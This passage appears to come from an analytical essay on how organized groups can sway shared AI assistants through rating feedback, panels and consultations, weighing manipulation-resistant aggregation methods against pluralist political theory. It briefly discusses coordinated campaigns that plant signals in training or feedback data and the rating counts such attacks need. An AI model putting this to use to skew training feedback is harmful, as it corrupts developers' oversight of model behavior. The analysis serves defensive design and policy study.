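A simpler way to make exaggeration pointless is to ignore how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study rules that settle each question by counting how many people are on each side. They prove that such rules are strategyproof for individuals if, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' work, preferences are weighted sums of known features. One such rule is random dictatorship, which answers each question as a randomly chosen rater would. A single trained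 model can reproduce this rule's average result, at least very closely, so the developer does not have to pick a rater at random each time.

The drawback is that a large majority with a weak preference can defeat a small minority with much to lose. In the worst case, the resulting loss of welfare has no limit. The loss may be smaller in real disagreements. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested random dictatorship on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and in all four it lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare. But some of the 2,387 people who judged chatbot answers ended up worse off than if the model had picked answers at random.

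Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof under certain conditions. Their conclusion differs from Kleine Buening and colleagues' because the two papers model different assistants. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer trains the assistant to do whatever scores best, so a small lie can change which answer it gives. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, if 51% of raters prefer an answer, the assistant gives it about 51% of the time, so a rater who lies can only make their preferred answer less likely. Their finding also requires raters who always choose the answer they prefer, and training questions that match the ones people later ask.

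The most important assumption for organized groups is that each rater's weight is set in advance, which isn't true of a rating button. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF already sets the weights implicitly, through who enters the pool of raters. Under a strategyproof rule, no single member of a coalition would have a reason to lie, but the coalition would have a strong reason to recruit more raters.

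Their paper also describes protecting minorities by setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone. Training then gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below that minimum. This would help users who would be badly harmed by a default, but it could also reward a group for overstating its injuries.

### Giving each group its share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an approach that limits what a whole group can gain, which makes it more relevant to coalitions. When 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, training for the highest score produces an assistant that always gives the first. A shift of two percentage points would reverse its behavior. Under the proposed approach, the assistant would give the first answer 51% of the time and the second 49%.

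With more than two options, the developer usually knows only how pairs of answers compare, not what share of people like each answer best. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit, u, on that share for every answer. If 30% of raters prefer answer A to its strongest rival, at most 30% can have A as their favorite. The method then gives each answer with a frequency proportional to its u.

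If a group makes up a share w of the raters, it can misreport its other preferences in any way it likes and still get its favorite answer no more often than

$$\frac{u}{u+1-w} \le \frac{1+w}{2}$$

The simple limit on the right is weak for small groups, at just over 50% for a group of 0.5%. The limit on the left is more useful. If only 5% of raters prefer the group's favorite answer to its strongest rival, the group can get that answer at most 4.8% of the time.

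Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Under standard RLHF, a group that misreported its preferences raised its favorite's chance of selection by an average of 6.1 percentage points. Under a version of their method that leans somewhat toward the majority, the gain was less than 0.1 points. However, people preferred the fully proportional version's choices to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. In a test with a small language model and real prompts, the gap was much smaller, at 76% against 77% in one category, though the measurements there were noisier.

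Proportional answers make more sense for questions of taste than for questions like the safe dose of a medicine, where an assistant that gave a mistaken minority's answer in proportion to its size would sometimes be dangerously wrong. The proportions are also based on the people who rated, so if the organized 0.5% of users supply a third of the ratings, the method will treat them as a third of the population.

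### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a technique for preventing a trained model from revealing any one person's data, and it also limits how much that data can influence the model. During training, the developer caps how much each example can change the model's parameters, then adds random noise. The cap weakens groups that rely on submitting extreme data.

The strength of the protection depends on a number called ε. Leaving aside a small probability of failure, adding or removing one record can multiply the chance of any given training outcome by at most e^ε. When ε is 1, that factor is about 2.7. For k records, the exponent becomes kε, so with ε still at 1, ten coordinated records could multiply the chance by up to about 22,000. A guarantee that is strong for one record is therefore almost meaningless for a modest group. It is also weak against one person who submits 200 ratings, unless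 the developer treats all of that person's ratings as a single record.

Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, tested how differential privacy affects collective action. They trained classifiers on résumés, handwritten digits, photographs and bank marketing records, with the privacy parameter ε between 1 and 15, while a simulated group tried to plant a signal. In all four cases, stronger privacy raised the critical mass the group needed but also made the classifiers less accurate. They conclude that a firm could not shut out a sizable group this way without making its own model uncompetitive. They did not test chat assistants.

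The loss of accuracy may be uneven, since earlier research found that differential privacy can reduce accuracy most for minority groups. Solanki and colleagues also worry that a firm could use privacy as a pretext for weakening its users' collective influence, though they found no specific evidence that any firm has. However, people might be more willing to join a campaign if they knew that the noise would hide their participation.

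### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Bridging methods depend on who agrees as well as how many people do. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The core of the system predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

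$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The average rating is μ, and i_u measures how generously the user rates. The numbers f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the system learns from past ratings and which in practice resembles a political left-right scale. Their product is large when the user and the note are on the same side. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for shared viewpoint, and it must be about 0.4 or higher. A thousand ratings from one side mostly raise the estimate of how partisan the note is, so they have little effect on i_n.

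In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, Polis sorted participants into groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 20% of the other scores 0.18, while one supported by 60% of each scores 0.36.

Requiring agreement from both sides makes it hard to push something through but fairly easy to block it. In 2025, Bao Tran Truong and colleagues published simulations of the Community Notes algorithm in which a minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress accurate notes that they targeted. Waiting for opponents to agree is also slow. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of submitted notes never appeared publicly, and that those that did took about two weeks on average that year. Most people who see a misleading post see it long before then. Such a delay matters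 much less to a developer that trains a new model every few months.

For shared AI, the harder problem is choosing which opponents have to agree. Beekeepers probably include people of every political opinion. If 2,000 of them rate an answer about pesticides, a system that checks for agreement between left and right may count the campaign as a broad consensus. The relevant opponents would be farmers and pesticide makers, and the system would detect that division only if enough of these opponents rated the same answers as the beekeepers. When the other side is a latent group, such as the 100 million users who each lose 20 cents, it may not show up in the ratings.

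### Identity checks, disclosure and bursts

Identity checks work best against fake participants. Requiring commenters to prove they were real people would have stopped most of the fake net neutrality comments. Checks also allow limits on how much each person can send. The attacker described by Hillel and colleagues needed 100 to 200 hostile ratings, which would take 20 to 40 verified accounts if each person could submit only five on any subject.

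Identity checks stop one person from posing as thousands, but an association can still easily find forty real people to manipulate a channel. The checks therefore hinder a lone manipulator much more than a coalition. A developer that adopts them should expect a larger share of the remaining manipulation to come from organized groups, as Olson's theory would predict.

The checks would also deter or exclude some honest users. People ask assistants about illnesses, debts and trouble at work, and some would stop giving feedback if it were tied to a passport. Others have no suitable documents. Proof of purchase, which Steam uses, is less intrusive but would exclude everyone on a free plan.

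Under disclosure rules, organizers would report that they had arranged a campaign and who had paid for it. The developer could then treat 2,000 similar ratings as the position of one association, look at its reasons, and ask farmers for theirs. Disclosure would not stop the campaign, and honest organizers would be the most likely to comply. The broadband companies' money passed through a chain of contractors, so a disclosure form might well have listed only the last one. Disclosure can also expose members of unpopular groups to retaliation. The US Supreme Court recognized this risk in 1958, when it ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights organization, to hand over its membership list.

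Burst detection looks for sudden surges or for accounts that behave too much alike. As with review bombing, it can miss a campaign spread over months and mistake a wave of independent complaints for a coordinated one. Beekeepers who rate truthfully, one account each, at ordinary times of day, would pass all of these tests because their accounts and ratings are genuine.

### The expert as an outlier

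Suppose one user in a thousand is a toxicologist, and the assistant has started understating the danger of combining two common medicines. A random panel of 1,000 users would include one toxicologist on average, but there is a 37% chance that it would include none. If a toxicologist is selected, she might rate the danger from 0 to 100 alongside four other people. If they answer 1, 2, 2 and 3, and she answers 95, the median is 2. Her rating has little effect for the same reason that the rater who pretended to want 100 had little effect: the median limits the influence of any extreme answer, whether or not it is correct.

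Most of the other designs treat her similarly. Counting sides gives her one vote in five. Proportional weighting has the assistant give her answer only some of the time, though it should always give it. Differential privacy limits the influence of an unusual correction, whether it is malicious or right. Bridging would serve her better if people on both sides could recognize a good explanation.

Limits on organized groups can disadvantage people who care intensely about an issue, as well as people who know a lot about it. If 60 users would like slightly shorter answers and 40 rely on the warnings that a shorter answer would leave out, any rule that ignores intensity will cut the warnings. The 40 could organize to show how much they need the warnings, but a channel built to resist organized groups would discount them for doing so.

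A developer could use random panels for questions of value and invited experts for questions of fact. OpenAI concluded in its own review that more consequential changes to its Spec needed further deliberation and expert input as well as survey responses. Someone would still have to classify each question. Whether an assistant is too permissive about pesticides, for example, depends partly on toxicology and partly on how much risk to bees people will accept for cheaper food, and beekeepers and manufacturers would each have strong opinions about which part should count.

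## The pluralist case for organized influence

A developer that relies on random panels, medians and burst detection is trying to limit the influence of organized groups. Pluralists, who welcome competition among such groups, doubt that this is the right goal. They would expect an AI assistant to give better answers about pesticides if beekeepers, farmers and manufacturers all campaigned than if none did. They have several reasons, some of which carry over from legislatures to AI assistants better than others.

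### Groups that check one another

The oldest argument for organized influence is that groups restrain each other. Madison wrote *Federalist 10* in November 1787 to win support for the US Constitution. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or the good of the community. He thought that abolishing the liberty that lets factions form would be worse than the factions themselves, and that giving everyone the same opinions was impossible, so he looked for ways to control factions' effects. He argued that a large republic would contain so many interests that none was likely to make up a majority, and that people who shared a bad motive would have trouble discovering their strength and acting together.

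Madison's argument about size concerned majority factions, so it doesn't show that a minority faction would struggle to capture an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. He thought minority factions were an easier problem because the majority could outvote them, but users don't vote on an assistant's defaults. Madison counted on the difficulty of acting together in a large population to protect against an oppressive majority. The same difficulty keeps the 100 million users from resisting the ten firms.

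Truman (1951), in *The Governmental Process*, described interest groups as people with shared attitudes who make claims on other groups. He thought they tended to form in waves. When a new technology or an economic crisis disrupts people's lives, those it harms organize, and their success prompts others to organize against them. Members who belong to several groups also moderate each group's demands. If many beekeepers also grow apples, a beekeepers' association can't call for a ban on every pesticide without losing members.

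Truman's most debatable claim was that officials take account of potential groups, people who share an interest but have not organized, because serious mistreatment could provoke them to organize. The #Keep4o campaign is a good example of a potential group becoming an organized one, but a default that slowly gets worse may never provoke its users to organize. And if Olson was right about latent groups, a developer has little reason to fear them.

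### When a few people care much more than the rest

Pluralists also argue that organizing lets people show how much they care, which a vote cannot do. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked what should happen when a minority wants something far more than the majority opposes it. He suspected that nobody would apply majority rule to every such case.

Dahl supported intense minorities cautiously. In *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, Kendall and Carey (1968) pointed out that his reason for departing from majority rule was practical rather than ethical, since he argued only that ignoring intense preferences can make a political system unstable. Morgan, an early reviewer, had already complained that Dahl refused to address the ethics. Dahl was also suspicious of constitutional protections for minorities because they too often protected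 the rich and powerful, as Democracy Paradox's *Robert A. Dahl* (2019) explains.

A numerical example shows the ethical reason that Dahl left out. Suppose a change to an assistant, such as longer warnings about mixing medicines, would reduce the welfare of 980 people by one unit each and raise the welfare of 20 others by 100 units each. The change would fail a head count by 980 to 20, but it would increase total welfare, because the gains add up to 2,000 units and the losses to only 980. Anyone who supports the change on these grounds has to believe that welfare can be compared between people and that large benefits to a few can outweigh small losses to many. Most people probably believe this about medicine warnings, though they might not if the 20 people who gained were shareholders.

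But the developer sees only what people claim. The change is worth making if each of the 20 gains more than 49 units. If they really gain 40, it does more harm than good, but they would still do best to claim 100. The other 980 have the same incentive to claim that they lose three units each, for a total of 2,940, which would defeat a change that deserved to pass. Once both sides know that the developer adds up claims, the developer can learn very little from the totals about anyone's real stake.

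### Paying to be believed

People can make a claim more credible by putting in effort that they would not put in if it were false. Suppose a campaign needs all 20 members of a group and would raise a change's chance of adoption by 50 percentage points. Taking part is then worth 50 units to a member who would gain 100 from the change, but only 20 units to one who would gain 40. If each member values the time and effort required at 25 units, the group with more to gain will campaign and the other will not. A developer who sees the campaign can infer that the change is worth making.

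The members spend 500 units in total on this proof, though, which is nearly all of the 510 units the campaign adds to expected welfare. That gain is half of the 1,020 that the change is worth to everyone together. A smaller campaign would preserve more of the gain, but if it cost less than 20 units a member, the group with the smaller stake would run it too.

Hill (2022), in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*, analyzed a similar problem in elections. In his model, two candidates compete for the votes of three people, two of whom favor one policy and one the other. The candidates know which policy each voter prefers but not how strongly. An intense voter cares more than twice as much as a mild one, and so has more at stake than two mild opponents combined. Hill found that intense voters will sometimes take costly political action just to show that they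 are intense, and that the candidates may then side with the minority, which can raise total welfare if the minority cares enough. He also considered a system that charges people according to how their reports affect others. It always picks the policy with the greatest total benefit, but the charges leave people no better off on average than they are under costly political action.

Hill's candidates respond to intense voters because those voters are more likely to change their vote over the issue. A developer has a similar reason to listen to customers who might leave, but much less reason to listen to people on a free plan or people who never use its product.

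A campaign that takes a lot of effort can also mislead. Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, found that a political leader can learn from the size of a protest, but that some extremists will protest regardless of what they know, to manipulate the leader, while apathetic people keep useful information to themselves. In *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann, 1995), policymakers learn from people who stay home as well as from those who act. A developer who knew that one side mobilizes easily could expect a large turnout from that side and treat only an unusually large one as informative. But the developer would need to know who organized the ratings and how much effort it took, and a log of thumbs-down clicks doesn't show either.

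Silence is even harder to interpret. Suppose each of the 980 would lose 2.5 units instead of one, so that the change does more harm than good. Cutting its chance of adoption by 50 percentage points is worth 1.25 units to each of them. If the effort of objecting is as bad for them as losing two units, they will stay silent, just as they would if the change took only one unit from them. The developer hears only from 20 people with a strong case, whether the change does more good or more harm.

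A campaign is also weak evidence of how strongly its members care if they didn't pay for it. When broadband companies bought 8.5 million fake comments, the spending showed how much the outcome was worth to the companies, not to the people whose names they used. What a payment shows also depends on wealth, since $1,000 is a serious sacrifice for a part-time beekeeper and nothing to a chemical company. Time is a fairer measure because everyone has the same number of hours, but letters take little time when an AI model writes them.

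### Becker and the cost of waste

The economist Gary Becker argued that competition between pressure groups limits how wasteful policy can become. In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983), one group seeks a subsidy and another pays for it through taxes. Each spends time and money on political pressure, and an influence function converts the pressure into a transfer:

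$$T = I(p_s, p_t)$$

T is the amount that moves from the taxed group to the subsidized one. It rises with p_s, the pressure from the group that wants the subsidy, and falls with p_t, the pressure from the group that pays. In Becker's full model, T also depends on the sizes of the two groups and other circumstances.

Taxes and subsidies usually destroy some value because they lead people to change what they work at, make or buy. Economists call this the deadweight loss. Hillman and Ursprung (2016) explain in *Where are the Rent Seekers?* that, because of this loss, taxpayers lose more than a dollar for each dollar the government collects, while recipients value each dollar of subsidy at less than a dollar. Taxpayers therefore have more reason to fight over that dollar than recipients do, and their advantage grows as the policy becomes more wasteful.

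The ten firms and their users can illustrate this. Suppose each side acts as one and, as in Esteban and Ray's model, the firms' chance of winning equals their share of total spending. The firms gain $10 million if they win. If each side spends the amount that serves it best, given what the other spends, the results are:

| Users' total loss | Firms spend | Users spend | Firms' chance of winning |
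|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (no waste) | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | 50% |
| $20 million | $2.2 million | $4.4 million | 33% |
| $40 million | $1.6 million | $6.4 million | 20% |

Waste makes the users fight harder and discourages the firms, as Becker predicted. But the users in this table act like one person with $20 million at stake. If free riding made them act on only 1% of their loss, the firms would win 98% of the time. Becker accounted for this by including in his model each group's efficiency at producing pressure, which depends heavily on how well the group controls free riding. He also concluded that successful groups tend to be small compared with the groups that pay for their subsidies. His result is therefore that more waste leads to more resistance if nothing else changes, which does little to protect a group that can't resist at all.

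Hillman and Ursprung's main objection is that Becker's account of waste leaves out what the groups spend on politics. *Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium* (Bullock, 2008) shows how much this can matter, using a numerical version of Becker's model. In an invented farm economy, a subsidy costs consumers $41.93 and brings farmers $34.55, a waste of $7.38. In reaching that outcome, consumers spend $41.27 on politics and farmers spend $50.15. The farmers therefore end up $15.61 poorer than they would be with no subsidy and no lobbying.

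Becker's argument also assumes that the people who pay can see what they are paying for. Hillman and Ursprung cite a counterexample from the economist Gordon Tullock. Bus drivers could ask for a raise, but voters would notice. If the city instead runs extra buses on routes with few passengers, it needs more drivers and their pay rises. This costs taxpayers more than a raise would, but few of them connect a nearly empty bus with a driver's wages. A brand recommendation inside an assistant works in much the same way. Users would not agree to send the ten firms 20 cents each, but they may not notice slightly worse advice that costs them just as much.

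Groups may also prefer a wasteful policy because it preserves their political power. According to *Inefficient Redistribution*, farmers may prefer price supports to cash, though cash is more efficient, because price supports keep more people in farming. But Becker's later work with Casey Mulligan, described in NBER's *More Efficient Tax Systems Lead to Bigger Government*, found that efficiency has a drawback too, because people resist more efficient taxes less and the government then collects more. If the same holds for AI, a developer that found a nearly painless way to favor paying brands should expect more brands to ask for this treatment.

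### What associations know and whom they represent

Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers argued in *Secondary Associations and Democratic Governance* (1992) that associations supply information that officials lack, let people with little money or power pool what they have, teach their members how to take part in politics, and can help carry out policy. They accepted that groups can also serve narrow interests at everyone else's expense. But they thought the existing set of groups could be changed, and that governments could encourage associations that cover most of the people affected and whose leaders answer to members.

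Jane Mansbridge argued in *A Deliberative Theory of Interest Representation* (1992) that groups can change what their members want. When leaders negotiate with opponents and report back, members may learn that a demand is impractical or that it harms people they care about. An economist who counts only what groups spend on lobbying misses this benefit.

The argument about information applies when a beekeepers' association supplies a developer with tested questions. Mansbridge's point applies only if the association also meets its opponents. If beekeepers only send ratings, or speak to the developer in private, they don't have to hear from a farmer who lost a crop.

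In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), Gunnar Trumbull examined policy on retailing, credit, medicines and farming in several countries and found that diffuse interests such as consumers often got their way, contrary to the assumption that unorganized people usually lose. He argued that a group's main difficulty is persuading officials that its demand is legitimate, which is harder for a narrow industry than for a large public. In his account, consumers win when activists, regulators and some companies ally around a story about the public interest. He also argued that industry had less influence over American pharmaceutical policy and European farm policy than people commonly think.

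Trumbull's cases are good evidence that diffuse interests can win without mass participation, but someone still has to act for them, as government regulators often did. AI users have some similar advocates in attorneys general, watchdog groups and journalists, but these mostly take up dramatic harms. A story about a chatbot that encouraged a suicide attracts allies much more easily than one about mediocre advice on kitchen appliances.

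### The upper-class accent

E. E. Schattschneider gave the best-known reply to the pluralists in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), writing that in their heaven "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent." His evidence included a congressional index of lobbying groups from the late 1940s, in which 825 of 1,247 represented business. He estimated that about 90% of people could not get into the pressure system. Counting organizations is a crude way to measure influence, since one large union may matter more than fifty small trade associations. But the lists show who had organized, and they fit Olson's explanation of why many groups never form.

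Dahl described American politics as "minorities rule", in which many competing minorities, rather than a majority or a single elite, get their way. Krouse (1982), in *Polyarchy & Participation*, recounts that critics read this as an excuse for rule by elites over an apathetic public. One of these critics was Jack Walker, in *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy* (1966). Dahl protested that he was describing the system, not recommending it. Krouse thinks the critics were mostly right about Dahl's early work, which praised the American system for giving any "active and legitimate" group a good chance of being heard, though this means little to people who are not active. Dahl later emphasized widening participation much more.

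In *The End of Liberalism* (1969), Theodore Lowi objected that American legislators habitually passed vague laws and left agencies to work out the details with the most interested groups. Private organizations ended up exercising public authority, and nobody else could tell what the rules were. His remedy was clear rules that officials had to apply as written. An AI developer could make the same mistake by publishing a behavior specification that only promises balance on pesticides, then letting whichever associations it knows decide what balance means.

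### Do the organized and the wealthy win?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in US policy and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They then compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income people, affluent people and major interest groups. The government adopted about 18% of changes when only a fifth of affluent people supported them, and about 45% when four-fifths did. Organized groups, particularly business groups, also had a substantial effect. After accounting for affluent people and organized groups, Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people had almost no effect. The groups' combined positions were also nearly unrelated to what the average citizen wanted, which contradicts the idea that competing groups together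 represent the public fairly.

Critics have concentrated on how rarely the rich and the middle class disagreed. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined the data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%. When two groups want nearly the same things, it is also hard to tell statistically which of them the government is following. Gilens has replied that ordinary people who get what they want only because the rich want it too don't have much power. That is a fair point about democracy, but it doesn't settle how often the rich prevail when the two groups disagree.

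*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the largest study of lobbying, gives pluralists some support. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues drew a random sample of 98 lobbying issues in Washington and followed them for four years. The side with more money, staff and connections did only slightly better than the other. One reason was that most sides were mixed, with wealthy companies and poor citizen groups often working together, so their resources tended to balance. Another was that lobbyists of every kind struggled to change anything, and policy stayed the same on about 60% of the issues.

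These findings offer only limited reassurance. Baumgartner and colleagues studied issues that lobbyists were already working on, so their sample mostly left out latent groups with no lobbyist. Existing policy may also reflect earlier victories by the wealthy, who then only need to prevent change. *Investing in Influence*, a theoretical paper, argues that persuasive lobbying can systematically move policy away from what majorities want, even when interest groups have reasons to moderate their demands.

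AI has little of the protection that deadlock provides in Congress. A bill must get through committees, two chambers and the president, so its opponents have many chances to stop it, whereas a developer can change a default for everyone in one release. Rich groups may therefore find it easier to use their resources to get what they want from an AI company than from Congress, though the company can also reverse a bad decision sooner.

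### Panels that dissolve and groups that last

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han apply the pluralist argument to AI in *AI and Democratic Publics* (2025). They object that researchers and AI companies interested in democracy have mostly pursued random selection and reasoned discussion among people with no stake in the result. They argue that real democratic politics depends on lasting groups with interests to defend. People work out what they want as members of these groups, and they accept compromises because they expect to deal with each other again and may do better next time.

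One example is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States, which David Robinson described in *Voices in the Code* (2022). Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate, but patients and donor families, who had different ideas of fairness, later joined it. The groups took a decade to agree. Not everyone was happy with the final version, but most of those involved could accept it.

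Their other main example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, 46 Muslim centers and community groups, rural organizers and about 500 childcare centers. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, which infuriated the coalition's progressive Christians but pleased many of its Muslim and rural members. The coalition could easily have split, but its leaders had been meeting for hours every month, and they negotiated a way to stay together. The next year they helped pass a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority.

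Farrell and Han chose successful examples, and they acknowledge that organized publics can do great harm, as when civic associations helped the Nazis rise in Weimar Germany. They also admit to overstating the contrast with random panels. Kidney patients and members of ISAIAH had institutions to bargain with and a clear idea of what they might win, but most users of an AI assistant have neither.

The pluralist argument is most persuasive about what happens after a consultation. When OpenAI rejected some of the proposals that came out of its survey, the participants had no organization through which to object. An association still exists when the next model comes out, and can repeat its tests and complain if a promised change has disappeared. Developers could keep random panels to measure what users in general want and rely on lasting groups to check that developers keep their promises.

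### When a small group gets a hearing without organizing

Speakers of a minority language are a hard case for anyone who wants to keep organized groups out. Suppose they make up 0.1% of an assistant's users, and it gives them a bad answer 40% of the time, compared with 5% for everyone else. The overall rate of bad answers is then 5.035% instead of 5%, a difference nobody watching the average would notice. But if the developer decides to test each language separately, with 500 answers in each, it will find about 200 bad answers in this language and about 25 in a typical one, without the speakers having to campaign.

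Small groups can therefore be heard without organizing if the developer or an outside researcher already measures how the assistant treats them, and if everyone agrees on what a bad answer is. It also helps if fixing the problem does little harm to other users. A wrong verb ending meets these conditions once someone runs the test, but the choice between two rival spelling systems doesn't, because speakers disagree about it. The developer then needs to hear from people who can speak for each side, and it can't identify those people from 500 test answers.

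Some language communities have powerful allies who can organize for them. Icelandic has fewer than 400,000 speakers, but Iceland's government and a local language-technology company, Miðeind, worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, using feedback from about 40 volunteers. France's government supports French through its public arena for comparing AI models. Many languages with far more speakers than Icelandic have no government to act for them. Their speakers would have the most to lose if a developer discounted organized groups, because an association may be their only way to get the developer's attention.

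### What pluralists need from the input channels

Competition among groups can produce fair results only under certain conditions. New groups must be able to enter, other people must be able to see who is influencing the outcome, and those who would lose must be able to respond. The routes into shared AI meet these conditions unevenly:

| Route | Open entry | Visible influence | Real opposition |
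|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings in an assistant | Yes | No | Rarely, since rivals can't see a campaign |
| Random panels | No | Partly, if the developer publishes the results | Yes, roughly in proportion to numbers |
| Councils and consultations | No | Seldom | Only if the developer invites both sides |
| Public campaigns and lawsuits | Yes, though lawsuits need lawyers | Mostly | Often |
| Published text | Yes | No, unless someone traces the source | Only if rivals notice |

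Schattschneider's criticism applies even to rating buttons, which look like the most open channel, because existing associations can direct clicks with much less effort than anyone else. Councils are closed by design, and the developer can correct for this only by thinking of the right people to invite.

Visibility would be the easiest condition to improve. When a US agency publishes the comments it receives, farmers can read what beekeepers have asked for and respond. An AI developer could publish a similar record of which organizations asked for a change in a default, what evidence they supplied, and what the company did. The developer would have to protect individuals' privacy, and some groups would stop giving frank advice. But without such a record, Truman's rival groups would not know of a disturbance to react to, and Becker's taxpayers would not know that they were paying.

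Publishing requests will not create opposition where the losers are a latent group, like the 100 million users. Many US states address a similar problem by paying for a consumer advocate, who argues for households when an electric utility asks to raise its rates. An advocate for an assistant's users could do the same when an organized group asks for a new default. But users would have good reason to doubt the advocate's independence if the developer paid the advocate's salary and could fire the advocate at will.
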